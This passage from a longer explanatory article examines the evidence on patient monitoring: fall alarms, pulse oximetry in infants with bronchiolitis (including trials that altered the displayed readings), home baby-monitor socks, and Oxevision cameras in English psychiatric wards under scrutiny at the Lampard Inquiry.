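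Measuring how much patients walk is no longer difficult. The sensors used in Switzerland are small enough to tape to a thigh and can record every step for a week. Researchers have used them to study activity, but without reporting falls, and the studies of alarms that counted falls did not use them. An AI camera that detects when a patient leaves the bed could presumably also log how many times a day this happens. If a hospital bought such a system and published the number of falls along with the number of times patients left their beds, readers could see whether a drop in falls had come with a drop in walking.

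Studies of walking programmes suggest that preventing falls and keeping patients moving are compatible goals. The Hospital Elder Life Program, which aims to prevent delirium and gets older patients moving, has also reduced falls. KFF Health News cites a study of its sites that found no reported falls while staff or volunteers were helping patients walk. In 2015 King studied a 26-bed unit where nurses encouraged patients to get up and recorded how often and how far they walked. Patients walked more, which may have been partly because the records gave nurses something to track besides falls.

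The largest American attempt to reduce the use of alarms is Alarm with Care, a trial that Turner and colleagues planned for 30 medical and surgical units, each in a different hospital. Every unit gets training, feedback on its alarm use and a local champion, and the trial compares intensive coaching with a lighter version. Preventing falls usually takes priority over reducing alarm use, but this trial's main outcome is the rate of alarm use. Falls and fall injuries are "balancing measures", which researchers track to check that reducing alarm use hasn't made them worse. Turner and colleagues list restricted mobility among the harms of alarms, but they do not name walking as a main or balancing measure.

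UC Davis' *De-Implementing Fall Prevention Alarms in Hospitals* lists the trial as in progress and closed to new participants. The planned completion date is August 31, 2026, according to Biotech Hunter's *Choosing Wisely*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. No results appear to have come out yet.

As part of the preparatory work, Turner, Al Taweel and colleagues (2026) asked 90 staff at 13 hospitals what would let them use fewer alarms (*Selecting and tailoring implementation strategies for deimplementing fall prevention alarms*). Staff rated several ideas as important but seldom saw them in practice, including precautions tailored to the patient instead of applied to everyone, and new roles such as the mobility technician, an employee who can help patients get up and walk. A technician costs more than a pressure pad, and a hospital that counts only falls may struggle to justify the salary.

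## Oxygen monitors for infants

Bronchiolitis is a viral infection of the small airways that mostly affects babies. About one baby in three catches it, and 2% to 3% of those have enough trouble breathing to need hospital care, according to *Less stringent target oxygen levels for acute bronchiolitis are safe and effective*, a summary from NIHR, England's public funder of health research. Treatment consists mainly of oxygen and fluids while the baby recovers, which takes most children about two weeks. Hospital staff therefore spend much of the stay monitoring the baby, and they watch the blood oxygen level most closely.

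A pulse oximeter estimates this level through the skin. A sensor wrapped around the foot shines red and infrared light through it, and blood absorbs the two colours differently depending on how much oxygen it carries. The device isolates the part of the signal that comes from the arteries, which pulses with the heartbeat, and converts the ratio of the two colours into a percentage called the oxygen saturation. Healthy babies usually have readings of 94% or more. An alarm sounds if the reading falls below a limit set by staff. The device doesn't need machine learning and, unlike an automated insulin pump, leaves every response to people.

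Babies with bronchiolitis often have short dips in oxygen saturation, even when they are getting better. Mucus plugs a small airway, and blood flowing past the blocked part of the lung picks up no oxygen until the plug shifts or the body redirects the blood. Breathing also becomes shallower and less regular during sleep. The dips can look dramatic on a screen because blood gives up its oxygen slowly at first and then quickly. Below about 90%, a small change in the lungs can move the reading by several points.

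In *Effect of Oxygen Desaturations on Subsequent Medical Visits* (2016), Principi, Coates and colleagues sent 118 infants with bronchiolitis home from an emergency department with oximeters whose readings their parents couldn't see. Saturation fell below 90% for at least a minute in 64% of them. Of the infants with these dips, 24% made an unplanned medical visit, compared with 26% of those without. In *Assessment of Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring in Infants With Bronchiolitis* (2024), Gardner, Curl and Hurley conclude from such research that a dip doesn't necessarily mean a baby is sicker, provided the baby isn't working harder to breathe.

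### What happened when doctors saw a higher number

Doctors who see a dip in oxygen may still act on it. Schuh, Freedman and colleagues (2014) suspected that routine oximetry had led doctors to admit babies who would once have gone home. In *Effect of Oximetry on Hospitalization in Bronchiolitis*, they tested this by altering the oxygen reading on the screen.

Researchers enrolled 213 otherwise healthy infants, aged 4 weeks to 12 months, who came to a Toronto emergency department with mild to moderate bronchiolitis between 2008 and 2013. All had a true oxygen saturation of at least 88%. The oximeter displayed the true reading for a randomly chosen half and a reading 3 points too high for the rest, so a baby at 90% appeared to be at 93%. The doctors didn't know which infants had the altered readings.

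Within 72 hours, 44 of the 108 infants with true readings (41%) had been hospitalized, compared with 26 of the 105 with raised readings (25%). These counts include any infant who received more than six hours of active hospital care, even without a formal admission. Raising the display by 3 points kept about one infant in six out of hospital, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 28.4).

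The infants in the two groups were about equally ill, so the displayed number must have caused the difference. A doctor who admits babies below 92%, for example, would admit a baby whose screen shows 90% but send the same baby home if the screen showed 93%. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that the gap between the groups disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the displayed reading. Three points is within the ordinary error of a hospital oximeter, so whether some babies are admitted probably depends on which device the nurse picks up.

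The infants with raised readings did no worse on anything the trial measured. Fifteen of them (14.3%) made an unscheduled medical visit within 72 hours, compared with 23 (21.3%) of those with true readings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups spent similar times in the emergency department and received extra oxygen about equally often, and no child needed intensive care.

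Those results are reassuring about common problems but provide little evidence about rare ones. If none of 105 infants suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be nearly 3%. If one baby in a thousand normally came to serious harm and the altered display doubled that risk, researchers would need about 23,500 infants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. The trial shows that doctors gave a small difference in the reading more weight than it seems to have deserved. It doesn't show that oximeters are useless, since doctors in both groups used one.

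The method required the researchers to mislead doctors about their own patients. According to NEJM Clinician, an accompanying editorial raised legitimate ethical questions about this but accepted that the researchers had taken great care to keep the infants safe.

### A lower oxygen target

The oxygen reading also helps doctors decide when a baby can leave hospital. National guidelines used to differ on the safe level. Scottish guidance from 2006 set a target of 94%, while the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) recommended 90%. *Oxygen saturation targets in infants with bronchiolitis (BIDS)* (Cunningham, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) compared the two targets in 615 infants at eight British hospitals.

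They also used altered oximeters. Half the infants had a standard device, and the other half had one that displayed 94% when the true saturation was 90%. Staff gave oxygen whenever the display fell below 94%, according to the limbic, a medical news service. Staff therefore followed the same rule for every infant but in effect treated half of them to the lower target of 90%.

The median time until the cough went away was 15 days in both groups, which met the researchers' preset criterion for equivalence, a difference of no more than two days either way. Infants on the lower target went home about 10 hours earlier. Twelve of them moved to a high-dependency unit, compared with eight on the higher target, and 12 returned to hospital, compared with 23. These two differences favor opposite targets, and both are based on too few events to show much about safety.

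Ten fewer hours in hospital matters to a family with a sick baby. English hospitals admitted children with bronchiolitis 30,451 times in 2011, so shortening the average stay by 10 hours would have saved roughly 12,700 days in hospital. NIHR puts the cost of the inpatient stay at £886 with the lower oxygen target and £1,055 with the higher one.

Some doctors worry more about the developing brain than about a lingering cough, and a trial that judged recovery by coughing can't resolve that concern. In 2015, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised giving oxygen when saturation stayed below 92%. In 2021 it nevertheless lowered the threshold to 90% for most babies older than six weeks.

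### Checking every four hours

Even with a sensible target, staff have to decide how often to measure. With continuous monitoring, the sensor stays on the baby and every dip in oxygen can set off an alarm. With intermittent monitoring, a nurse briefly attaches the sensor every few hours to take a reading.

In *Intermittent vs Continuous Pulse Oximetry in Hospitalized Infants With Stabilized Bronchiolitis*, Mahant, Wahi and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 229 infants at hospitals in Ontario to continuous monitoring or to checks every four hours. Some infants were still on oxygen, but all had been stable for six hours. Everyone knew which monitoring each infant received.

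| Outcome after randomization | Checks every four hours | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to discharge | 27.6 hours | 25.4 hours |
| Started on oxygen | 4 of 114 | 9 of 115 |
| Moved to intensive care | 1 of 114 | 2 of 115 |
| Readmitted to hospital | 3 of 114 | 4 of 115 |
| Parents' average anxiety score | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Parents' median workdays missed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Nurses' satisfaction, out of 10 | 8.6 | 7.1 |

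Only the difference in nurses' satisfaction was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that continuous monitoring does little for stable infants, but it also weakens one of the main complaints against the practice. Earlier studies of hospital records had suggested that babies on continuous monitors stay longer, because staff notice more brief dips in oxygen levels and give more oxygen. In this trial, babies on continuous monitors went home slightly sooner, if anything, with a confidence interval from 1.9 hours in favour of intermittent checks to 6.3 hours in favour of continuous monitoring.

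Perhaps monitoring prolongs a stay mostly in its early hours, before these infants joined the trial. The hospitals also used an oxygen target of about 90% for both groups, which leaves fewer dips for anyone to react to. Whatever the reason, the randomized evidence that babies spend more time in hospital comes from the trials of displayed readings and targets, and doesn't extend to continuous monitoring itself.

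The cost difference between intermittent and continuous monitoring is also uncertain. In *Cost-effectiveness of Intermittent vs Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring in Infants*, Moretti, Jegathisawaran and colleagues (2022) estimated that intermittent checks saved 548 Canadian dollars per patient, with a plausible range from a saving of $18,486 to an extra cost of $8,105. They found no sign that parents took more days off work afterwards if their infants were monitored less in hospital.

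### What the baby bears

The clearest burden of continuous monitoring is noise. *Association between clinician team structure and continuous pulse oximetry overuse among infants* (Kern‐Goldberger, Faerber and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found 6.7 alarms an hour when staff monitored infants contrary to guidelines and 0.5 when they followed them, or about 160 alarms a day instead of 12. *Alarm Burden of Excess Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring Among Patients With Bronchiolitis* (Rasooly, Makeneni and colleagues, 2021) notes that such alarms can disturb families' sleep. Like bed alarms, they can also make staff slower to respond, so some of the burden falls on other, sicker children.

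The sensor on the baby's foot and the wire running to the machine also make feeding and cuddling more awkward. A visible dip in the oxygen reading can lead to more oxygen, a blood test or an X-ray. Gardner and colleagues saw something like this in a Canadian emergency department, but they observed only 18 infants. Three of the six on continuous monitors had a chest X-ray, compared with one of the other 12. Those six had lower oxygen and faster breathing on arrival, so they may simply have needed more tests.

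Checks every four hours also have a drawback, because a nurse may have to wake a sleeping baby to take a reading. Some clinicians leave the sensor on for that reason. Mahant and colleagues didn't report how well the babies slept, which would have been a useful comparison.

Infants can't consent or even assent, so in the Ontario trial their parents gave written consent for them. Ordinary care can be less formal. In the emergency department that Gardner and colleagues studied, nurses chose which babies to monitor before a doctor had seen them, and the department had no specific criteria for the choice. A parent who arrives to find a monitor already in use may not realize that there was a choice.

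### Why clinicians keep monitoring

American guidelines discourage continuous oximetry for babies with bronchiolitis who aren't receiving oxygen. In a 2020 study described in *Constant Pulse Oximetry Monitoring Too Much for Infants with Bronchiolitis*, from Cincinnati Children's, the rate of unneeded monitoring ranged from 6% to 82% across hospitals. Differences in how ill the babies were can hardly explain a range that wide, so local habit probably accounts for much of it.

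Gardner and colleagues summarize interviews with hospital staff that help explain the habit. Clinicians found the monitor reassuring and believed that parents wanted it. They found it hard to look after very sick and mildly ill children at once, and had fewer colleagues at night. Some hospitals had no clear rule for when to stop monitoring, and their electronic order forms often included continuous oximetry. Someone then has to decide to take the sensor off, and may fear blame, as nurses do with bed alarms.

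Parents in the Ontario trial were about equally anxious with either kind of monitoring, so clinicians may be wrong about what calms parents. Clinicians' fear of missing something is harder to dismiss, because a baby can stop breathing between two checks and a trial of 229 infants is much too small to show how often a continuous monitor would prevent a death. The case for a monitor is much stronger for babies who are very young or premature or have already had pauses in breathing, because they are in the most danger. An older infant who is feeding well and no longer needs oxygen has much less to gain from one.

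### Getting hospitals to stop

Researchers in the United States and Canada have been working to reduce this monitoring, as others have with fall alarms. Faerber, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainment of continuous pulse oximetry deimplementation*, analysed 2,053 observations of children who were not receiving oxygen in a pilot at six hospitals. Before the hospitals began teaching staff about the guidelines and giving them feedback on their performance, 53% were on continuous monitors. The figure fell to 22% during the teaching and feedback. After these ended, it rose at all six hospitals and reached 37% overall.

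The Eliminating Monitor Overuse trial tests ways to make the change last. *Sustainable deimplementation of continuous pulse oximetry monitoring in children hospitalized with bronchiolitis* (2022), by Bonafide, Xiao and colleagues, describes two strategies. The first, "unlearning", repeats the pilot's approach. Staff attend teaching sessions and see a weekly chart comparing their hospital with others. When observers find a baby on a monitor for no apparent reason, they may ask a clinician, without judgement, why the baby is being monitored.

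The second strategy adds "substitution", which gives staff an alternative to continuous monitoring. The hospital builds a step-by-step guide into its electronic records for when to use spot checks and when to take the sensor off. This clinical decision support prompts staff to monitor less, and it stays in place after the teachers and observers have gone.

Bonafide's interim report appears in *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024). Monitoring went against the guidelines in 54% of 2,323 observations before the campaign and in 30% of 2,051 observations at 36 hospitals during it. The two strategies did equally well at that stage. Bonafide had expected this because the software was meant to have its effect later.

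The researchers then stopped the teaching and feedback and returned the following winter. They posted results in February 2026, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah. A later substudy gives a good idea of the hospitals' overall results. Kern‐Goldberger and colleagues combined data from the campaign and the following winter and found overuse in 1,204 of 4,134 observations (29.1%). About half the observations came from each period, so if the rate was 30% during the campaign, it must have been about 28% the next winter.

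So the hospitals seem to have kept their improvement, unlike those in the pilot. The combined figure can't show whether the software was responsible, because it includes hospitals with and without the new guide. Before the trial, 27 of the 36 hospitals already had some decision support for oximetry, which could make the two strategies harder to tell apart. Attitudes to monitoring may also have been changing anyway.

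Kern‐Goldberger and colleagues found less monitor overuse among doctors in training than among more experienced doctors. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, overuse was 30.7% when a trainee handled the orders and 36.0% when a senior doctor handled them directly. The researchers suggest that trainees have fewer fixed habits and that nurses may find it easier to propose to them that a monitor be removed. The result depends heavily on the adjustment, because in the raw counts trainees' patients were on monitors slightly more often, 30.2% of the time against 28.9%.

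The trial also tracks whether high-risk infants go without monitoring they should have, much as Alarm with Care tracks falls.

### Baby monitors at home

Parents can now buy similar technology for a healthy baby. The best-known product, a sock made by the American company Owlet, measures pulse and oxygen through the foot and sends the readings to a phone. If a reading crosses a set limit, a base station sounds an alarm. Many buyers fear sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, usually during sleep.

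Early tests of accuracy were mixed. *Accuracy of Pulse Oximetry-Based Home Baby Monitors* (2018), by Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, compared two products with a medical oximeter on 30 infants in hospital. The Owlet sock of the time detected low oxygen inconsistently, and a rival, Baby Vida, never detected it. A monitor that misses low oxygen may be worse than none if parents trust it and ignore a baby who looks ill.

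In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Owlet that it was selling a medical device without authorization, because the sock's alarms were meant to identify low oxygen and a slow pulse. Owlet withdrew the sock from sale in the United States and released a new one without those alarms. In 2023 the FDA cleared a prescription version, BabySat, and later authorized the company's Dream Sock, with health alerts, for parents of healthy babies to buy directly. The agency accepted both devices' measurements and alerts for their stated uses, which doesn't mean that either device prevents SIDS.

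The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) advises parents not to use home monitors as a way to reduce the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). It knows of no good evidence that they work, and it worries that parents who rely on one may become less careful about safe sleep. It mainly advises parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, on a firm, flat surface with no soft bedding. SIDS deaths in the United States fell by about half in the 1990s after a campaign for back-sleeping.

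Owlet argues mostly that its monitoring sock gives parents peace of mind. New parents already get up at night to check that their baby is breathing, and the company says the sock lets them sleep. Most customers in its own survey reported less anxiety and better sleep. That benefit could be real, and it should count as much as any burden. But the survey had no comparison group, and parents who couldn't stand the alarms may have stopped using the sock and not responded.

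A false alarm can easily lead to an emergency department visit. Doctors there may find nothing wrong but still order blood tests or keep the baby overnight as a precaution. The Toronto trial suggests that a low reading can sway even doctors, who, unlike most parents, are trained to examine a baby and judge its breathing. Researchers have not yet measured well how often these socks lead to emergency visits, or how many visits they prevent by reassuring parents.

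A rough calculation shows that the case for monitoring socks depends on whether they prevent deaths. About one American baby in a thousand dies of SIDS or another sleep-related cause. Among 10,000 babies wearing the socks, about ten would therefore die in their first year if the socks made no difference. Suppose false alarms send one baby in 50 to hospital, causing 200 unnecessary visits. If the socks prevented even one of the ten deaths, most parents would readily accept those visits. If they prevented none, the visits would achieve nothing, however terrible the death that parents had hoped to avoid.

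Doctors prescribe home monitors for some infants, such as those who leave hospital still needing oxygen. These infants have a much higher risk than most of a dangerous fall in oxygen, and the hospital can teach their parents what to do when the alarm sounds.

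## Camera monitoring in psychiatric wards

Some cameras can estimate a person's pulse from across a room. Psychiatric hospitals in England have put such cameras in patients' bedrooms, mainly to prevent self-harm, assaults and falls. The *Brief guide* for inspectors at England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), describes the technology as widespread since at least 2018. The best-known system is Oxevision. Its maker, Oxehealth, renamed itself LIO in 2025 and now uses that name for the system too. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reports that half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used it.

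Much of what the public knows about Oxevision comes from an inquiry chaired by Baroness Kate Lampard, which is examining the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. Some of them had an Oxevision camera in their bedroom when they died. Their families argue that the cameras invaded patients' privacy and also made them less safe, because staff watched a screen instead of visiting. If they are right, hospitals intruded heavily on patients' privacy to reduce one harm and may not have reduced it.

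### How the camera works

*Campaign group Stop Oxevision gives evidence to Lampard Inquiry* (2025), an account by the law firm Bindmans, describes an infrared-sensitive camera in the patient's bedroom. Like an oximeter, the software estimates pulse from slight changes in the light coming from the skin with each heartbeat. It estimates breathing from small body movements. It also tracks the patient's location and alerts staff to activity that might mean danger, such as an unusually long time in the bathroom. Systems of this kind can record clear or blurred video clips of up to 15 seconds.

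Like a bed alarm, the software alerts staff that something may be happening now, and they decide how to respond. It does not predict who will attempt suicide.

Two statisticians from the University of Oxford, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, reviewed 45 papers on the technology for the Lampard Inquiry (2026). They found that the camera's readings could match those of ward staff if the patient kept still and enough skin was visible. Tattoos can interfere with them, and the tests covered only some skin tones. The studies in psychiatric wards didn't report patients' skin colour, so nobody can tell from them whether the system works equally well for everyone.

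At night, nurses on a psychiatric ward regularly check that sleeping patients are alive, often by opening the door or shining a torch through a window. This wakes people who badly need sleep. A nurse who can confirm a patient's pulse and breathing on a screen can let the patient sleep. The camera may therefore make protection less disruptive, although being watched by it is a burden too.

### A 44% reduction, or 22%

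Most of the evidence that the cameras reduce self-harm comes from a single study, according to CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025). In that study, Ndebele and colleagues (2024) examined one men's and one women's ward in Coventry and Warwickshire before and after the hospital installed Oxevision, and compared them with wards that had no cameras. Self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44% relative to the comparison wards, and incidents in which a patient used a ligature fell by 48%. Employees of Oxehealth took part in the study.

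On the wards with cameras, self-harm fell by only 22%, a change that was not statistically significant. The rest of the 44% reduction comes from a rise in self-harm on the comparison wards, because Ndebele and colleagues divided the change on the camera wards by the change on the comparison wards. With a camera-ward rate of 0.78 times its old level and a ratio of 0.56 between the groups, the comparison-ward rate must have risen to 0.78/0.56, or about 1.4 times its old level. The study does not explain this rise.

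Dividing by the change on comparison wards is reasonable if those wards show what would have happened without the cameras. Donnelly told the inquiry that if self-harm had risen across many comparison wards, a 22% fall elsewhere would look more impressive. But there were only a few wards, and the hospital chose which ones got cameras. One or two newly admitted patients who often harm themselves can raise a small ward's rate for months. Chua and colleagues argued in an editorial that setting a fall on some wards against a rise on others exaggerates the benefit, and the two statisticians agreed. CQC's published summary includes the 44% and 48% figures but not the 22%.

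Other favourable results come from studies without comparison wards. In an earlier study, Ndebele and colleagues looked at a men's psychiatric intensive care unit, a small ward for the most acutely ill patients, with cameras in 12 bedrooms. Using data on 31 patients, they found fewer assaults and less rapid tranquillization (giving drugs to calm someone quickly) in the year after installation than in the year before. Assaults in bedrooms also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. The CQC review also mentions a trust that reported 26% less use of restraint in four such units.

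In one study, two dementia wards had fewer falls at night after cameras were installed, and staff spent 71% fewer hours on enhanced observation of individual patients. But the hospital had also changed its observation policy during the study, so the researchers rightly drew no conclusion from the 71% drop. In other before-and-after studies, a change in staffing, medication or the mix of patients could have skewed the results without anyone noticing.

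### The disputed meta-analysis

Kekic and colleagues (2026) tried to address the problem of small studies by pooling incident reports from six NHS trusts. They looked at self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid tranquillization, and reported a "promising association" between the cameras and fewer safety incidents. They acknowledged that this didn't prove the cameras were responsible.

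According to Christodoulou, the researchers' method of combining the figures assumes that the cameras have the same true effect everywhere and that results differ between trusts only by chance. She called this a relatively strong assumption, and she and Donnelly found no formal test of it, although the researchers published separate results for each trust and ward.

The assumption can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose, as an invented example, that six trusts each measure the effect on a logarithmic scale with a standard error of 0.2, and the average result is a 20% fall in incidents. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the standard error of the average is 0.2/√6, or 0.08. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a 32% fall to a 6% fall, which is significant. If the true effect instead varies between trusts with a standard deviation of 0.3, because some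 wards use the system well and others badly, the standard error becomes √((0.2² + 0.3²)/6), or 0.15. The interval then runs from a 40% fall to a 7% rise, so the same data no longer show a significant effect.

A critique listed on the same website as Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) argues that the meta-analysis shows no statistically significant association for four of the five outcomes. Stop Oxevision is a campaign led by current and former patients, so it also takes a side in this dispute. Even a flawless pooling method couldn't fix the problems in the original data, which came mostly from wards that compared one period with another.

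A journal retracted an earlier version of the meta-analysis, published in 2023, because some of the authors worked for Oxehealth and had not declared this in the conflicts of interest section. They had named the company as their employer elsewhere, but the reviewers didn't know because the journal hid names and affiliations from them. Kekic objected to the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

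The statisticians estimated that about a third of the papers they reviewed had a conflict of interest at the time of the work. Fiona Scolding KC, the barrister for LIO, pointed out that companies often fund medical research. Donnelly agreed, but said such research often has safeguards, such as analysts who don't know which group received the product, or an independent board that checks the data. The statisticians noticed no systematic difference between the findings of papers with and without conflicts, though they had too few comparable papers to test this well.

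NHS England, which runs the health service, commissioned an independent review from researchers at a government-funded policy unit. The review, published by Griffiths and colleagues in *BMC Medicine* in 2024, found insufficient evidence that surveillance technology in psychiatric wards improved safety or saved money. It covered 32 studies of bedroom cameras, body-worn cameras and other devices, and their results were too different to pool. In another independent review, for CQC, the consultancy SQW reached a similar view after examining 68 documents and interviewing 11 people. It also noted that much of the material came either from organizations with an interest in the technology or from campaigners against it.

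Donnelly and Christodoulou found "low to moderate support" for the idea that the cameras improve some safety outcomes. A benefit is possible, but its size is highly uncertain.

### What patients have to bear

Sophie Alderman was 27 and had a long history of serious mental illness and self-harm when she killed herself at Rochford Hospital in Essex in August 2022. Her bedroom had an Oxevision camera. Her mother, Tammy Smith, said that Sophie's illness made her afraid of being spied on and deeply uncomfortable with cameras, and told the inquiry that the monitoring had contributed to her paranoia.

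Her case points to a problem that bed alarms and oximeters rarely raise. Under the threshold formula, c/(rL), protection is normally easiest to justify for people at high risk. But on a psychiatric ward, some of the patients at highest risk also find a camera hardest to bear. If a patient with paranoia suffers five times the burden of a patient who soon forgets the camera, the threshold for using it is five times higher. The distress might also raise the risk. CQC's review refers to patients whose experiences suggested that the technology could increase self-harm or change the form it took.

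Some patients have reportedly slept outside their bedrooms to avoid the camera. Others may welcome it, particularly if it means staff no longer shine a torch in their faces several times a night. The maker advertises better sleep as one of the main benefits. Donnelly thought this benefit plausible, but added that patients who go longer without seeing anyone might also feel neglected.

Researchers haven't established how common any of these reactions is. Many of the studies reviewed for the inquiry included no interviews with patients. Dewa and colleagues did interview patients for a qualitative study, and worked with patient advisers to identify the main themes. The statisticians praised this approach but found few other studies like it. A survey alone might not give a reliable estimate, since hospital patients with bed alarms answered far more favourably on questionnaires than in interviews.

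Patients' answers also depend on what staff have told them. Hat Porter, a researcher who represents Stop Oxevision, told the inquiry that promotional material used opaque terms such as "optical sensor" and that hospitals relied on posters to explain the system. A patient who thinks the device is a thermometer may not object to it. Donnelly accepted that people with incomplete information might change their minds if they had all of it. She also said that some patients may object because they misunderstand how the system works.

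### From posters to consent

Hospitals often installed Oxevision throughout a ward and treated it as part of the room. Under the threshold rule, this set the threshold at zero, because every patient with a bedroom there qualified for monitoring. Smith said there was no clear record that Sophie had understood the camera or agreed to it, or that anyone had considered how it might affect her.

A justification for using cameras in one setting can carry over to another. The Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026), for example, describes how NELFT, a trust in north-east London, decided to use Oxevision on its inpatient wards after a pilot that began in June 2021 in a seclusion suite. Seclusion means keeping a very disturbed patient alone in a secure room, where staff already have to watch closely. A camera there takes away little privacy, whereas in an ordinary bedroom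 it may take away the only privacy a patient has on the ward.

NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, national guidance issued in February 2025, rule out a "blanket approach" to using such systems on a whole ward. Staff should always seek consent from a patient who has the capacity to give it, and explain what the system does and how the hospital will use the data. The care plan should state why this patient needs the technology, when staff will review it and how the patient can withdraw consent.

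When a patient lacks capacity, staff should ask someone with legal authority to decide, such as a parent or a person with power of attorney. If nobody has that authority, staff must decide in the patient's best interests. Many patients regain capacity during their stay, and staff must then ask them directly before continuing to monitor them. A camera that was justified on the night of admission may therefore need to be switched off a week later.

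Under the principles, trusts should also examine the evidence before they buy the technology. If there is little good evidence, a trust that still wants to go ahead should run an independently evaluated trial before using the technology everywhere. But many trusts had already been using cameras for years when this advice appeared.

CQC's guide for inspectors, published in August 2025, is less demanding in places. For patients detained under the Mental Health Act, it says that hospitals should follow the Act's code of practice and consider the patient's views. It mentions consent or a best-interests assessment only for patients who are not detained. It also suggests signs showing where the cameras are, but a patient who isn't free to leave can do little about a camera unless staff are willing to switch it off.

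Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust now leaves the Oxevision camera off unless a patient gives informed consent. It adopted this rule after a patient known as Miss B complained. The health service ombudsman took up her case and in March 2026 ordered the trust to compensate her for failings in its use of Oxevision. According to Stop Oxevision, the trust considered pausing the system but chose to keep it with new controls.

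Switching from opt-out to opt-in matters because very ill people often don't complain about what is already happening to them. An opt-in rule also makes the benefit of the cameras harder to assess, since patients who agree to a camera may differ from those who refuse. It weakens the financial case too, because a trust with a camera in every bedroom may pay the same fee but gets no benefit from the cameras that patients leave off.

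### Watching instead of visiting

The most serious charge against Oxevision is that staff relied on it instead of checking patients in person. Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in 2021. Nina Ali, a solicitor for her family, said staff had muted the system's alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes before they found her unresponsive in her room. Other witnesses described staff muting alerts or turning down the volume, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*.

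The maker says the system should support care by staff and never replace it. Whether a camera makes patients safer depends heavily on whether staff follow that advice. Suppose visits alone would catch 60% of emergencies in time, the camera alone would catch 50%, and the two succeed or fail independently. The table shows what happens if staff visit less, and then if they also mute half the alerts.

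| | Caught by visits | Caught by camera | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits only | 60% | none | 60% |
| Camera added, same visits | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Camera added, fewer visits | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Fewer visits, half the alerts muted | 20% | 25% | 40% |

These invented numbers show how a camera that works as designed can leave patients no safer, or put them in more danger. In the third row, patients bear the burden of the camera for no gain. Unlike a camera, a nurse who looks in can ask how someone is feeling, and the answer may reveal a crisis before there is anything for software to detect. Smith told the inquiry that camera monitoring "actually takes away human interaction," as reported in Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*.

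The financial case for Oxevision gave hospitals a reason to cut staff time. Malcolm and colleagues, whose institute received funding from Oxehealth, modelled the costs for several kinds of ward. Most of the savings came from fewer hours of one-to-one observation, in which a staff member stays with a single patient. For acute adult wards they assumed a 20% cut in these hours, but the confidence interval ran from a 36% cut to a 13% increase. When they left out the savings from one-to-one observation, the system no longer saved money.

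In the model, an average-sized psychiatric intensive care ward saved about £72,000 a year. That saving assumed a 7% cut in one-to-one hours, a figure taken from a single study whose results were also compatible with a 41% increase. Without the cut, the estimated saving was £1,140.

Fewer one-to-one hours might be good for patients. Having a stranger within sight all day and night is a considerable burden, and some patients would be grateful if a camera allowed staff to step back safely. NHS England accepts that technology can free staff from other work to spend more time with patients, but it says hospitals shouldn't use technology introduced specifically to reduce that time. CQC tells inspectors that these systems should not be used to reduce staffing. A hospital can't save money by cutting staff hours and also give those hours back to patients. Few studies measured changes in face-to-face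 contact, so it isn't clear which of these hospitals usually did.

Shortly before the hearing, on July 15, 2026, a journal retracted another economic study, by Buckley and colleagues, citing inconsistent data sources, poorly justified assumptions and a risk of bias. All the authors agreed to the retraction. They had not had access to all the clinical data behind their model. According to the paper, the maker was also jointly involved in the decision to publish, which raises the question of whether it would have allowed an unfavourable study to appear.

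Many managers may have relied on such studies. Donnelly expected most people who buy technology for the health service to have little statistical training and usually go by the summaries. In the discussion section of one paper, Malcolm and colleagues wrote that the system "was shown to save costs" on acute wards, a stronger claim than their figures supported.

### The call to switch the cameras off

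In December 2025, lawyers for Stop Oxevision asked Lampard to make an interim recommendation that the Essex trust stop using the system in bedrooms within three months. She replied that she wanted more evidence first. The inquiry held three weeks of hearings in July 2026, on technology among other subjects, and returned to the question in October.

By then the families wanted action beyond Essex. On October 20 Peter Mant KC, who represents more than 70 bereaved families, asked for Oxevision to be suspended in psychiatric wards across England and for lifesaving training to be compulsory for staff. Brenda Campbell KC, who represents other families and Stop Oxevision, wanted its use in bedrooms and wards to end. In *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech*, NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called for the whole health service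 to stop using Oxevision immediately.

LIO defends the system as useful for many patients. Its head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, told the inquiry in October 2025 that the system "may not be suitable for everyone". Asked whether filming a patient around the clock was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered, "Possibly, yes." She also said that in 1,774 incidents the system had helped staff respond to a patient who could otherwise have come to serious harm.

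That number doesn't measure how many people the system saved. Staff would have noticed some of those emergencies anyway, and nobody counted the ones they missed because they were relying on the screen. The inquiry also heard that five patients in Essex died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while Oxevision was monitoring them. It is impossible to tell from these deaths whether the cameras raised or lowered the risk without knowing how many patients had cameras, how ill they were and how many died in rooms without cameras.

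The individual cases show more about how the system fails. If staff can mute an alert without anyone noticing, patients are less protected than they and their families have reason to believe. Hospitals could fix part of this by recording every muted alert and checking how quickly staff reach the room. It would be harder to stop nurses on an understaffed ward from skipping a visit because the patient looks fine on screen.

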